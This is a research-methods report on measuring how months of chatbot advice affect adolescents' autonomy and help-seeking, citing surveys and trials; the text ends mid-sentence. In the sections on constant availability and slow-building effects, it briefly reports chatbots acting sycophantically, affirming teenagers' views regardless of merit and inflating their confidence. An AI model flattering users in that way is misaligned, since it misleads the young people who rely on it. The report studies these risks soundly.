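# Measuring the Long-Run Effects of AI Advisors on Adolescents' Judgment

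## What are AI advisors, and why might their effects take months to appear?

An AI advisor is any AI system that a person asks for guidance on what to think or do, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. ChatGPT is an advisor when a 15-year-old asks it whether to apologise to a friend, but not when the same 15-year-old asks it for a picture of a dragon. Many adolescents now ask chatbots about their health, quarrels and homework, and about what to study and what to believe. It is an open question whether months of these answers change the people who ask, and it is hard to study.

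The possible changes concern autonomy, help-seeking and belief formation. Autonomy means acting and judging from reasons one has examined and endorses, even if one takes plenty of help. Help-seeking involves recognising a problem, choosing a source of help, disclosing the problem and then acting on the help received. Belief formation is how someone comes to hold a view, whatever that view is. Evidence on adolescents is thin even for mental health, which has had more attention. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research and finds mostly cross-sectional studies, which question each person once, and very little work that followed the same adolescents over time.

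### Assistants, companions and tutors

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on almost any topic. People use companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika mainly for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, usually because the makers intended that use. Tutors such as Khanmigo teach school subjects.

These categories overlap. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, points out that a general chatbot can become a companion in private, and so looks at how a system behaves with a teenager rather than what kind of product it is. One child wrote "ChatGPT is my friend" in the survey for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Studies therefore need to record what teenagers ask, because recording only which app they opened will miss a good deal of advice and some companionship.

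### How many adolescents ask AI for advice?

Estimates of how many young people ask AI for advice depend heavily on the question. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 a narrower question in the autumn of 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used chatbots, but only 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice.

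Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 86% who used AI in any form, 57% had asked it about their health or body, 49% had asked about decisions on their future, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. All three shares rose with age. Among users aged 16 and 17, 64% had asked for advice about their future and 48% had talked about feelings.

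Survey results on AI use during distress vary even more widely. Nearly 3% of adolescents in England had used chatbots for mental health support, according to Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026). The research organisation RAND estimated 19% for Americans aged 12 to 21, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). More than half of American middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, according to The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). These figures can all be right. A student who asks a chatbot for jokes on a lonely evening is using AI while lonely, but might not describe that as mental health support.

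The 37% who discussed feelings are a share of AI users, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. More than a third of those who discussed feelings did so less than once a month. Only about 13% of AI users did so at least weekly, and that smaller group matters most for any effect that builds through repetition. How often teenagers seek advice also varies by country. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17, found that more than 30% of those in the United States and Brazil frequently sought AI advice on topics such as health and college planning. In France, the share was at most 10 to 15% on any topic.

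### What is still developing

Adolescents are working out who they are and whose opinions matter, while learning to make their own decisions. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that between ages 13 and 18, the drive for autonomy develops faster than critical judgment. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before the prefrontal systems that support planning and restraint. A teenager may reason well about a dilemma in a quiet classroom but much less well with friends watching. During these years, teenagers also turn from their parents towards their peers, whose reactions start to matter more to them.

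Those reactions are often unpleasant. Friends disagree, take offence, and sometimes stop replying. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that teenagers learn from this friction, because an unexpected reaction prompts them to revise an assumption or try another approach. A chatbot tuned to be agreeable gives them fewer unexpected reactions. This last claim is a plausible inference from research on how adolescents learn from people, backed by consultations with experts and companies, but it isn't a finding about chatbot users.

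### An advisor that is always available

A chatbot is available at one in the morning, when a teenager's parents, friends and school counsellor are asleep. Some teenagers can use it to rehearse a difficult conversation or find words for a worry they have never spoken aloud. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest for teenagers who are rural, disabled, LGBTQIA+ or short of access to counselling, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. In the survey by Bickham and colleagues, 59% of American and Brazilian users found AI advice helpful for making informed decisions, and more than half of users in all three countries surveyed had also asked parents or peers about the same topics. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given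 them information about where to find mental health support.

The other 61% had never received such information. The convenience that helps an isolated teenager also gives a well-supported one less reason to ask other people for advice. A father who never hears his child's questions can't notice that the same kind keeps coming up. AIs can also be sycophantic, tending to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not that is warranted, and in experiments this has made people surer of themselves after a single conversation. The effect of a chatbot's advice depends heavily on what the teenager would have done without it. A mediocre answer may be an improvement if the teenager would otherwise have asked no one, but even a good answer may leave the teenager worse off in some way if it replaces a talk with a patient aunt.

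### Four ways an effect can build slowly

Most of these costs and benefits would not appear on the day of the conversation. Surgo Health reported in 2026 that young Americans with mental health struggles commonly felt short-term relief after using AI, but that this relief did not consistently turn into positive experiences over time. A conversation that looks harmless could matter later in at least four ways.

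The simplest reason the effects might take months to appear is that they accumulate. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas says he was frightened of one of his first chemistry tests and kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. One reassuring answer presumably has no lasting effect. But suppose, with invented numbers, that each such conversation raises a teenager's need for reassurance by 0.01 standard deviations (a common measure of how much people differ), and that 5% of the accumulated total fades before the next conversation. The total then climbs towards a ceiling of 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2 standard deviations. At two conversations a week, it takes about 45 conversations, or roughly five months, to reach 90% of that ceiling. If half the total fades each time, the ceiling is only 0.02, which is too small to worry about. A single-session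 study could in principle measure the effect of one conversation, but not how quickly it fades, which determines whether the total becomes large enough to be a problem.

AI advisors can also deprive teenagers of practice. Teenagers who met Ha's group described peers who went to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner. Ha and colleagues use the term "relational displacement" for using AI instead of talking with people. Similarly, 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those do so in ways that offload critical thinking, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). In a single session, a teenager may well write a better apology or essay with a chatbot's help. Any loss appears months later, when the teenager has to manage an argument or an exam alone.

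AI advisors may also gradually change whom adolescents ask for advice. A girl who asks a chatbot about a rash and gets a clear answer in seconds might next ask it why she sleeps badly, and months later it may not occur to her to take a more serious worry to her father. Most children still go to people first. Only 5% of those aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media that they would go to an AI chatbot first about feelings and personal problems. For health questions the figure was 12%, and 27% among daily AI users. For schoolwork it rose from 14% at ages 9 to 12 to 38% at 16 and 17. The schoolwork figures compare different children at one time, so the increase may reflect age rather than habit. A laboratory session can't settle which it is, because the experimenter chooses the source of advice for the participant.

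The slowest effect to appear is probably a change in what a teenager expects of other people. After months of instant sympathy from a chatbot, a boy might tell a friend about a break-up and get a reply the next day suggesting that he was partly to blame. He may take this for coldness and stop confiding. Ha and colleagues include such shifts in what they call "maladaptive relational learning", and Susana Ortega, a high-school student and co-author, told ASU News that AI is "programmed to like you". Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of AI users who had never done so. However, children who already felt misunderstood may have been more likely to discuss their feelings with AI in the first place. In a single-session study, researchers would ask the boy to rate the chatbot, but not how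 his friends now compare with it.

### Telling an effect from growing up

In September, a hypothetical 14-year-old named Maya starts asking a chatbot, most evenings, about trouble with her friends. By March, she rarely talks to her mother about these problems, and she is less sure of her own decisions than she was. The chatbot may or may not have caused these changes.

The chatbot's effect on Maya is the difference between how she was in March and how she would have been by then without it. Nobody can observe how she would have been, and how she was in September is a poor substitute, because 14-year-olds drift from parents towards friends anyway. Researchers therefore have to estimate it from other people, and the quality of a study depends largely on how comparable those people are to her.

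Comparing Maya with a classmate who never uses chatbots could mislead in two ways. Maya's best friend may have moved away in August, which left her with more free evenings to use the chatbot and also lowered her confidence. The move would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the use of the technology and the outcome, and it could make the chatbot seem harmful even if it had no effect. Or her confidence may have dropped first, over the summer, and self-doubt may have led her to use the chatbot. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect leads to the supposed cause.

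Current surveys can't rule out either explanation. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. It warned that loneliness might lead to AI use, AI use might lead to loneliness, or something else might lead to both. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children in worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make things worse.

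A cohort study measures the same people repeatedly without assigning what they use. If researchers had questioned Maya and 2,000 others in June, September, December and March, they could see whether her confidence fell before or after she took up the chatbot, and compare her months of heavier and lighter use. They would not know that her friend had moved away unless they had asked. Ha's group is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month cohort study. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey in later years with different children, so it will show changes in the population but not in individual children.

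A randomised trial deals with influences like a friend moving away by assigning AI advisors at random. Suppose 1,000 14-year-olds join, and a coin toss decides whether each gets an advisor for six months. Best friends will move away at about the same rate in both groups, and other influences, including those nobody thought to measure, will also be roughly balanced. A difference between the groups' averages in March then comes from the assignment or from luck. In practice, many of the teenagers assigned to go without an advisor would use one anyway, which shrinks the difference. The trial also measures an average effect, which may differ from the effect on Maya.

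Suppose the trial scores willingness to ask an adult for help from 0 to 100. The group without the advisor averages 60, the group with it averages 57, and the standard deviation is 15. The effect size (d) is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, which is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the teenagers without the advisor score above the average of those with it. That share would be 50% if the advisor had no effect.

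Researchers account for luck with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the study many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Pew's margin of error of 3.3 points works the same way and puts its 12% between about 9% and 15%. That margin covers only luck in who answered and does not account for how Pew worded the question. With 500 teenagers in each group, the interval for the effect in Maya's trial runs from about 0.08 to 0.32, so the advisor probably reduced willingness to ask an adult by a small or moderate amount. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −0.19 to 0.59, and the same three-point difference would be compatible with a large decline, no effect, or a slight improvement.

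## How can a young person's autonomy be measured?

The word "autonomy" can mean deciding without help, endorsing one's own choices, or being competent to decide. Months of AI advice could raise one of these and lower another, so a reported change in "autonomy" means little unless the researchers say which one they measured.

Suppose 14-year-old Maya plans her weekends alone only because nobody will help her. Her parents say she is old enough to sort out her own problems. She is independent, but she doesn't endorse this arrangement. Her classmate Daniel asks his father about almost everything because he values his father's opinion, so he scores low on independence and high on endorsement. He may still decide badly, for instance by sitting through a dull film because he has already paid for the ticket. If autonomy means acting from reasons one has examined and endorses, Daniel comes closer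 to it than Maya, provided he has also thought about whether his father's advice is any good.

Mixing up different meanings of autonomy has caused confusion. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) describes two studies of "emotional autonomy" in Dutch adolescents from similar backgrounds. The studies used scales that had the same name but measured different things. The more autonomous adolescents had more depressed moods in one study and fewer in the other.

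### Questionnaires on independence and endorsement

*On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning*, by Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues, measured independence and endorsement separately in 707 Belgian students aged 14 to 20. The students rated who decided each of 20 issues, such as what clothes they wore, from 1 ("My parents alone") to 5 ("I alone"), and their average rating was their independence score. For the three issues they rated highest, they then rated possible reasons for deciding independently. "Because this is personally important to me" counted as endorsement, "because I would feel bad if I didn't" as pressure from within, and "because I am forced by others" as pressure from outside. They did the same for the three issues on which they relied most on their parents.

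Independence was only weakly correlated with these reasons, from −0.19 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Students who decided more things alone reported more drinking and rule-breaking, while those who willingly relied on their parents reported less of both and higher well-being. Beyers and colleagues describe a similar study of 573 Chinese students, aged 16 on average, in which independence was unrelated to well-being but endorsement predicted it. Both studies questioned each student only once, so perhaps happier teenagers find it easier to trust their parents. Still, a study that counted all reliance as lost autonomy would probably misclassify some of its best-adjusted participants.

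Chatbots create a new problem for the independence score, because its answer choices mention only parents and "I". A girl who takes every quarrel to ChatGPT and does what it suggests could truthfully answer "I alone". If she used to ask her father, switching to ChatGPT would raise her score. Researchers studying AI advisors would have to add AI to the answer choices.

Other questionnaires come from self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a sense of choice rather than a lack of help. *Parent–adolescent communication in a digital world* used five items, such as "I feel free to do the things I want to do". Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items agree, was 0.77, above the 0.7 that researchers often treat as acceptable. *Trajectories of Individuating and Relating Autonomy in Adolescence* gave adolescents a 12-item scale on four occasions, with alphas between 0.84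 and 0.90. Half of the items concern knowing one's own mind ("I always know what I really want"), and the other half concern staying connected to parents. Teenagers therefore score higher if they agree that "I listen to my parents' opinions when making important decisions".

The main weakness of these scales is that they record how autonomous a person feels. A boy whose chatbot agrees with everything he proposes may feel free and, after six months, more certain of what he wants. His score would then rise even if he had stopped examining his reasons. An interviewer could check whether he still examines them by asking him to explain a recent decision and give the best objection to it, though scoring such answers takes far more work than adding up ratings.

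### Tests of decision-making competence

Confidence is less likely to inflate scores on competence tests, because most of the tasks have right answers or check whether a person's answers are consistent. Demiraslan Çevik, Doğan and colleagues (2019) adapted one of these tests for ages 9 to 14 in *Validation of Pre-Adolescent Decision-Making Competence in Turkish students*. In one task, children rate a treatment for colds that works for 75% of users and, about ten days later, one that fails for 25%. Good decision-makers give both the same rating. In another task, children choose a games console for someone who cares only about ease of use.

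The confidence task may be the most relevant to AI advisors. Children answer 18 true-or-false questions and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% to 100%. The score is 1 minus the gap between their average confidence and the share of answers they get right. A child who is 80% sure on average and gets 60% right scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If sycophantic advice makes teenagers surer without making them better informed, this score should fall.

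Parts of these tests are unreliable. The Turkish version's four tasks had alphas between 0.39 and 0.54. The test takes 40 to 50 minutes, and some children got bored and skipped questions. When 96 children took it again after two weeks, their total scores correlated at only 0.45, and the average rose by about a sixth of a standard deviation. That rise could be due to chance or practice, and it is nearly as large as the effect of 0.2 in Maya's hypothetical trial.

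A related test for older teenagers has similar problems. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) report alphas of 0.19 for framing and 0.13 for sunk costs (money already spent, like Daniel's ticket) among 416 Americans aged about 19. The sunk-cost task had only two questions. The adult version has more, and its framing task reached an alpha of 0.70. The overall score does seem to capture something lasting. Among 146 people who took the youth test at 19 and the adult test at 30, the first score predicted the second, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. But a trait that persists for 11 years may not change much in six months. The tests also leave an age gap, because the children's version stops at 14 and the youth version was validated at 18 and 19.

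### What does a dependence score show?

The Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight statements, each rated from 1 to 7. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish version on 200 Paraguayan university students aged 18 to 55. One statement, in translation, is "If I couldn't use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". The scale had good internal consistency (alpha = 0.83). Students averaged 22 points out of 56, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer to every statement.

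A high score shows that someone feels more reliant on chatbots than others who took the questionnaire, but not that their judgment has got worse or that the chatbot caused the reliance. A student with dyslexia might feel uncomfortable without a chatbot because it reads difficult texts aloud to him, but still form his own opinions about them. Another student might get the same score because he can't choose his lunch without asking a chatbot. The scale has no cut-off, so researchers can't use it to say what percentage of students are dependent.

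The score is not a good proxy for distress either. Its correlations with anxiety and depression were 0.07 and 0.10, and neither was distinguishable from zero. None of the eight statements is about whether the student believes what the chatbot says, although Barrios and colleagues describe the scale as covering excessive trust in chatbot answers. One statement is about keeping chatbots running in the background, which is fairly ordinary with a useful program.

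A version for adolescents would probably need different questions. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots, using an AI classifier to find posts that teenagers had probably written. Some of the writers felt guilt, obligation or grief towards companion chatbots that they knew were artificial. Namvarpour and colleagues also discuss separating problematic use from frequent use by asking about harmful consequences, loss of control and the displacement of valued activities. Such questions could distinguish a teenager who has twice tried and failed to stop using an app from one who opens it just as often to practise French.

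### How much weight does a teenager give to advice?

Psychologists can also watch what people do with advice. In the judge-advisor task, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

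Suppose a girl guesses that 40 of the 100 students in her year have tried vaping. She then sees a chatbot's estimate of 60 and changes hers to 55. Her weight on advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40, and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's figure. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. If the chatbot's estimate had been 41 and she had moved to 43, her weight would be 3.

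The right weight depends on how good the advice is, so a low weight doesn't necessarily show autonomy. With a weight of 0.75, the girl's change of mind cuts her error from 18 to 3 if the true number is 58, but raises it from 5 to 20 if the true number is 35.

A standard formula gives the best weight for the girl to put on the chatbot's guess, provided that their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If her guesses typically miss by 20 and the chatbot's by 10, the weight that minimises her average squared error is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8. If those numbers are swapped, it is 0.2. In both cases the best weight reduces her typical miss to about 9. A teenager who always stuck to her first guess would typically miss by 20 instead of 9 in the first case, but by 10 instead of 9 in the second.

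A better test mixes sound advice with bad advice and compares the weight a young person gives to each. A boy who gives a weight of 0.1 to everything isn't judging the advice, even though he looks independent, and neither is a friend who gives 0.9 to everything. A girl who gives 0.7 to sound advice and 0.2 to bad advice is telling them apart. The bad advice must contain an error that a careful reader could catch, such as a mistake in arithmetic or a claim that contradicts the question, or the test will measure luck. Researchers could repeat the test with fresh questions after six months. It would be worrying if the weight on bad advice had grown compared with a group that had no AI advisor.

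Personal advice is harder to fit into this format. A teenager could rate from 0 to 100 how much she was to blame for a quarrel, read a chatbot's view and then rate it again, but there is no correct rating to compare hers with. Researchers could instead write a story containing a fact that clearly matters, such as that a friend missed a party because she was in hospital, and then give the teenager advice that ignores it.

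### What happens when the AI is taken away?

A teenager may do well with an AI advisor but learn little. The obvious way to check is to take the AI away and see how she does. Education researchers have done this more than anyone else. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a large trial of this kind in a Turkish high school and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains most of the details.

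Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, roughly ages 14 to 17, took part in four 90-minute maths sessions during the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books, laptops or AI. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their notes and textbook. Another also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

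During practice, the textbook group scored 28% on average. GPT Base raised scores by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36, relative gains of 48% and 127%. In the exam, the textbook group scored 32%, and the GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 points). This is the 17% fall the trial is known for, an effect size of about 0.2. GPT Tutor's students scored almost the same as the textbook group, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm without producing any lasting benefit.

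The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message themselves, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Wrong answers greatly lowered practice scores but had much less effect on exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch, rather than learning its mistakes, so a more accurate model might not solve the problem. Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This is a good reason not to rely on teenagers' own reports of whether AI helps them.

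The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial measured what students failed to learn that day and not the erosion of a skill over months. Newer trials have had mixed results:

- In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 of 153 students learning to write proofs got an AI chatbot earlier than the rest. While only they had it, they scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On an exam without AI they scored 2.5 points lower, but the interval runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher, so the true effect could be zero.
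- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), college students who had AI for one learning session scored 7 percentage points higher than those who studied without it. The gain in knowledge was still there a week later.
- In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science, exams that English students usually take at 16, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor than with their usual revision. However, 31% of the 929 pupils missed the final test, and more of them came from the group without the tutor.
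- *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved maths and reading performance but left participants less persistent and less successful once they had to work alone.

The results probably depend a good deal on whether students use the AI to understand the work or to avoid it. For advice about friends or feelings, a removal test might ask a teenager to handle a new dilemma alone, by writing an apology or listing what she would want to know before deciding. The test should be repeated, because someone who has just lost a chatbot may do badly at first from lack of practice and then recover. In one experiment in which people stopped using AI, autonomy rose only after a delay.

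### Measuring something that grows anyway

Most measures of autonomy would change between 13 and 17 even if chatbots did not exist. Beyers and colleagues describe a Belgian study that measured 309 adolescents' independence from their parents at 13, 15 and 17. By the study's estimates, all of them became more independent.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, ordinary growth would look like an effect of the AI advisor. Suppose teenagers who use an advisor for a year go from 30 to 33 on an autonomy scale, while similar teenagers without one go from 30 to 35. Anyone looking only at the users would see a three-point gain and miss that the advisor had reduced their growth by two points.

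In the Belgian study, independence grew only 31% as much between 15 and 17 as it had between 13 and 15. If the participants had all started using chatbots at 15, the slowdown might be wrongly attributed to them, so a comparison group has to be the same age. Faster growth isn't always better, since the adolescents who were already very independent at 13 had more stress and deviant behaviour than those who separated from their parents gradually.

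A comparison over time also assumes that the scale means the same thing at each age, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance. A 13-year-old who reads "I feel free to do the things I want to do" may think of bedtimes, while a 16-year-old may think of parties and a part-time job. In a simple model, the answer to an item is:

Answer = starting level + (sensitivity × autonomy) + random error

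An item's starting level is the answer expected from someone with zero autonomy, and its sensitivity is how much the expected answer rises with each extra point of autonomy. Suppose Maya's true autonomy is 3 at both 13 and 16, and the sensitivity is 1 at both ages. If the starting level is 0 at 13 and 0.5 at 16, her expected answer rises from 3 to 3.5 although her autonomy hasn't changed. To compare averages across ages, researchers need to show that the sensitivities and starting levels stay the same, at least for most items. A high alpha at each age doesn't show this, because answers to the items can be closely correlated at both ages even if the items' meaning has changed.

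A randomised trial removes part of the problem, because any change with age in how teenagers understand the questions affects both groups equally if they are the same age. But the AI advisor itself may also change how its users understand the questions, which could bias the comparison. After six months with a chatbot, a girl may come to think of asking it as deciding "on my own", while a girl in the other group would still count it as getting help. Tests of behaviour, such as whether teenagers reject bad advice or solve a problem unaided, are less affected, although a problem that is difficult at 13 may be too easy at 16 to reveal any difference.

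## How can changes in help-seeking be measured?

Researchers can ask teenagers whom they would turn to with a problem, ask whom they have turned to, or record what they do. These methods often produce different results. Whichever method they use, researchers need to measure help-seeking from both people and AI, because teenagers who start asking a chatbot for help may talk to people less, just as much, or more.

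### The steps of help-seeking

Suppose Maya has slept badly since a quarrel with her friends three weeks ago. To get help, she has to notice that something is wrong, decide to ask, choose whom to ask, say what is really bothering her, and act on the answer. She can stop at any step or go back to an earlier one. *Autonomy versus support* describes a similar model by the psychologist Debra Rickwood, in which a person decides at each stage whether to go on.

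It is better to measure the steps of help-seeking separately, because a chatbot could help with one step and hinder another. For example, it might help a teenager realise how unhappy she is, yet make her less likely to tell her mother. A single help-seeking score could miss both changes.

Researchers can measure noticing by describing a fictional person and checking whether participants recognise the problem. One version of the *General Help-Seeking Questionnaire* describes Jake, who has felt overwhelmed and unable to relax for two weeks. This version has one item on recognising such problems and another on the need for help.

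*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Adolescent Problems, Coping Efficacy, and Mood States* measured the decision to seek help with a question about the past month. Respondents could answer that they had few or no problems, had problems but didn't need professional help, needed help but hadn't tried to get it, or had sought help. These answers distinguish a girl who has stopped seeing a counsellor because she feels better from one who has stopped but still thinks she needs help.

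Most questionnaires focus on where teenagers turn for help. What they disclose is harder to measure, because a teenager can ask for help and leave out the main problem. For example, a boy might ask his father for tips on sleeping without mentioning that his classmates are bullying him. Researchers would have to ask what he told each person and, a few weeks later, whether he followed the advice.

### What teenagers intend and what they do

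The General Help-Seeking Questionnaire measures intentions by asking participants to imagine having a personal or emotional problem and rate how likely they would be to seek help from a partner, a friend, a parent, a doctor and several other sources, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). They then do the same for suicidal thoughts. In the Actual Help-Seeking Questionnaire, which measures behaviour, participants answer yes or no to whether they sought help from each source during a set period, such as the past three weeks, and briefly describe the problem. They can also answer that they had a problem but asked nobody for help.

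Wilson, Deane and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Help-Seeking Intentions*, gave both questionnaires to 218 Australian students aged 12 to 19 and repeated them three weeks later. For personal problems, the students' average rating of their intention to seek help was 5.1 for friends, 4.8 for parents and 2.7 for mental health professionals. The ratings were fairly stable but predicted behaviour only weakly, correlating with actual help-seeking over the next three weeks at 0.31 for friends, 0.23 for parents and 0.17 for professionals. The correlations were low partly because three weeks is a short time. Only 9% of the students saw a professional, and many of the others may have had no reason to.

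A longer study found an even wider gap between intending to seek help and seeking it. *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems* (Doll, Michel and colleagues, 2021) followed 307 people in Switzerland, initially aged 16 to 40, for three years. At the start, 85% said they would probably or definitely seek professional help for a serious emotional problem. All 307 had some sign of a mental health problem during the study, but only 22.5% sought any help. The figure was 23% among those who had intended to and 17% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some who didn't seek help may have felt that their problems weren't serious enough. Intentions did predict later help-seeking in *Ready, Willing and Able?*, which studied people who already had untreated depressive symptoms, so intentions may be more informative when people have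 a real problem in mind.

A study of AI advisors should use help-seeking behaviour as its main outcome and treat intentions to seek help as an early sign at best. Few studies of help-seeking have measured behaviour. *School-Based Mental Health Education* cites a review of 27 studies, of which eight examined help-seeking and only three measured behaviour, all by self-report. The school programme in that paper instead counts the cards on which students ask for help for themselves or a friend.

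AI companies' chat logs are another source of data, but the results depend heavily on what counts as seeking help. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90% touched on mental health in some way. Logs also can't show whether a user later turned to someone she knows, such as an aunt.

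### How to add an AI option

The instructions for the *General Help-Seeking Questionnaire* tell researchers to adapt the list of sources of help to the people they are studying, so they can add "an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Character.AI". *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a study of Saudi women, listed AI alongside family, friends, specialists and general practitioners.

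Some of the other wording then has to change. The original question is about seeking help from "the following people", and one of the items is "I would not seek help from anyone". As with the independence score, a boy who takes all his problems to ChatGPT could give the same answer to that item as one who keeps them to himself. Two separate items would be clearer, one about not asking any person and another about not asking any person or AI.

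Researchers should also keep the AI rating out of any total score. *Evaluating a Web-Based Mental Health Service for Secondary School Students in Australia*, the plan for a school trial, adds up ratings for 13 sources, including websites. If Maya's rating for her mother fell from 6 to 3 while her rating for AI rose from 2 to 5, a total that included both would not change. Totals can be questionable even without AI. In *Effectiveness of a Brief Digitized Contact-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health Stigma*, young adults' ratings for partners, friends, parents and relatives had alphas of only 0.51 to 0.55. This low consistency is unsurprising, since someone with a good best friend may have little need to ask a cousin. Analysing each source separately is safer.

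### Substitution, addition and referral

When more teenagers ask AI for help, they may be using it instead of a person (substitution), using it in addition to a person (addition), or being led by it to a person (referral). Suppose researchers survey 100 adolescents in September and again in March, and all of them had a personal problem in the month before each survey. In September, 20 had asked an AI about their problem. In March, the same 20 had asked an AI, and so had 20 others.

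With substitution, the new users asked a person in September but ask only the AI in March. With addition, they asked a person in September and ask both a person and the AI in March. With referral, they asked nobody in September but talked to someone after the AI encouraged them to.

| Asked in the past month | September | March, substitution | March, addition | March, referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
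| An AI | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A person | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A survey that asked only about AI would show the same rise from 20 to 40 in all three cases. Also asking "Did you talk to a person about this problem?" would distinguish them.

The totals can still mislead because teenagers will not all behave the same way. If ten of the new users had stopped asking people and the other ten had started, the number who asked a person would stay at 60, which looks like addition. It would also stay at 60 if all 20 had asked nobody in September and only the AI in March. Researchers therefore have to link each adolescent's answers from September and March. They should also ask those who talked to a person whether the AI led them to do so, because there may be another reason, such as the school hiring a popular counsellor in January. They still need a comparison group of the same age.

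### What RAND's survey can and cannot show

RAND's estimate of 19% comes from a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, described in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The survey found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares this with 13.1% a year earlier.

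The rise is not clear-cut. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier survey, which took place in February and March 2025, only eight or nine months before the later one. The earlier survey did not mention stress, and it used an additional survey panel. Regular use also seems not to have grown. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of those who had sought such advice did so at least monthly, which was 8.6% of all respondents. In the later survey, 42.8% did, which was 8.2% of all respondents. If the two surveys are comparable, almost all the growth was in occasional use.

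In the later survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this purpose, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult. The question covered only whether they had told anyone about using the chatbot, not whether they had talked to anyone about the problem. If Maya told her mother about the quarrel but told nobody that she had also asked ChatGPT, she would count among the 63.3%.

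Users were also more likely to have talked to a physician about their mental health. The published percentages imply that about 30% of users had done so in the past six months, compared with 19% of everyone else. This might seem to show that chatbots add to human help, but it fits all three patterns:

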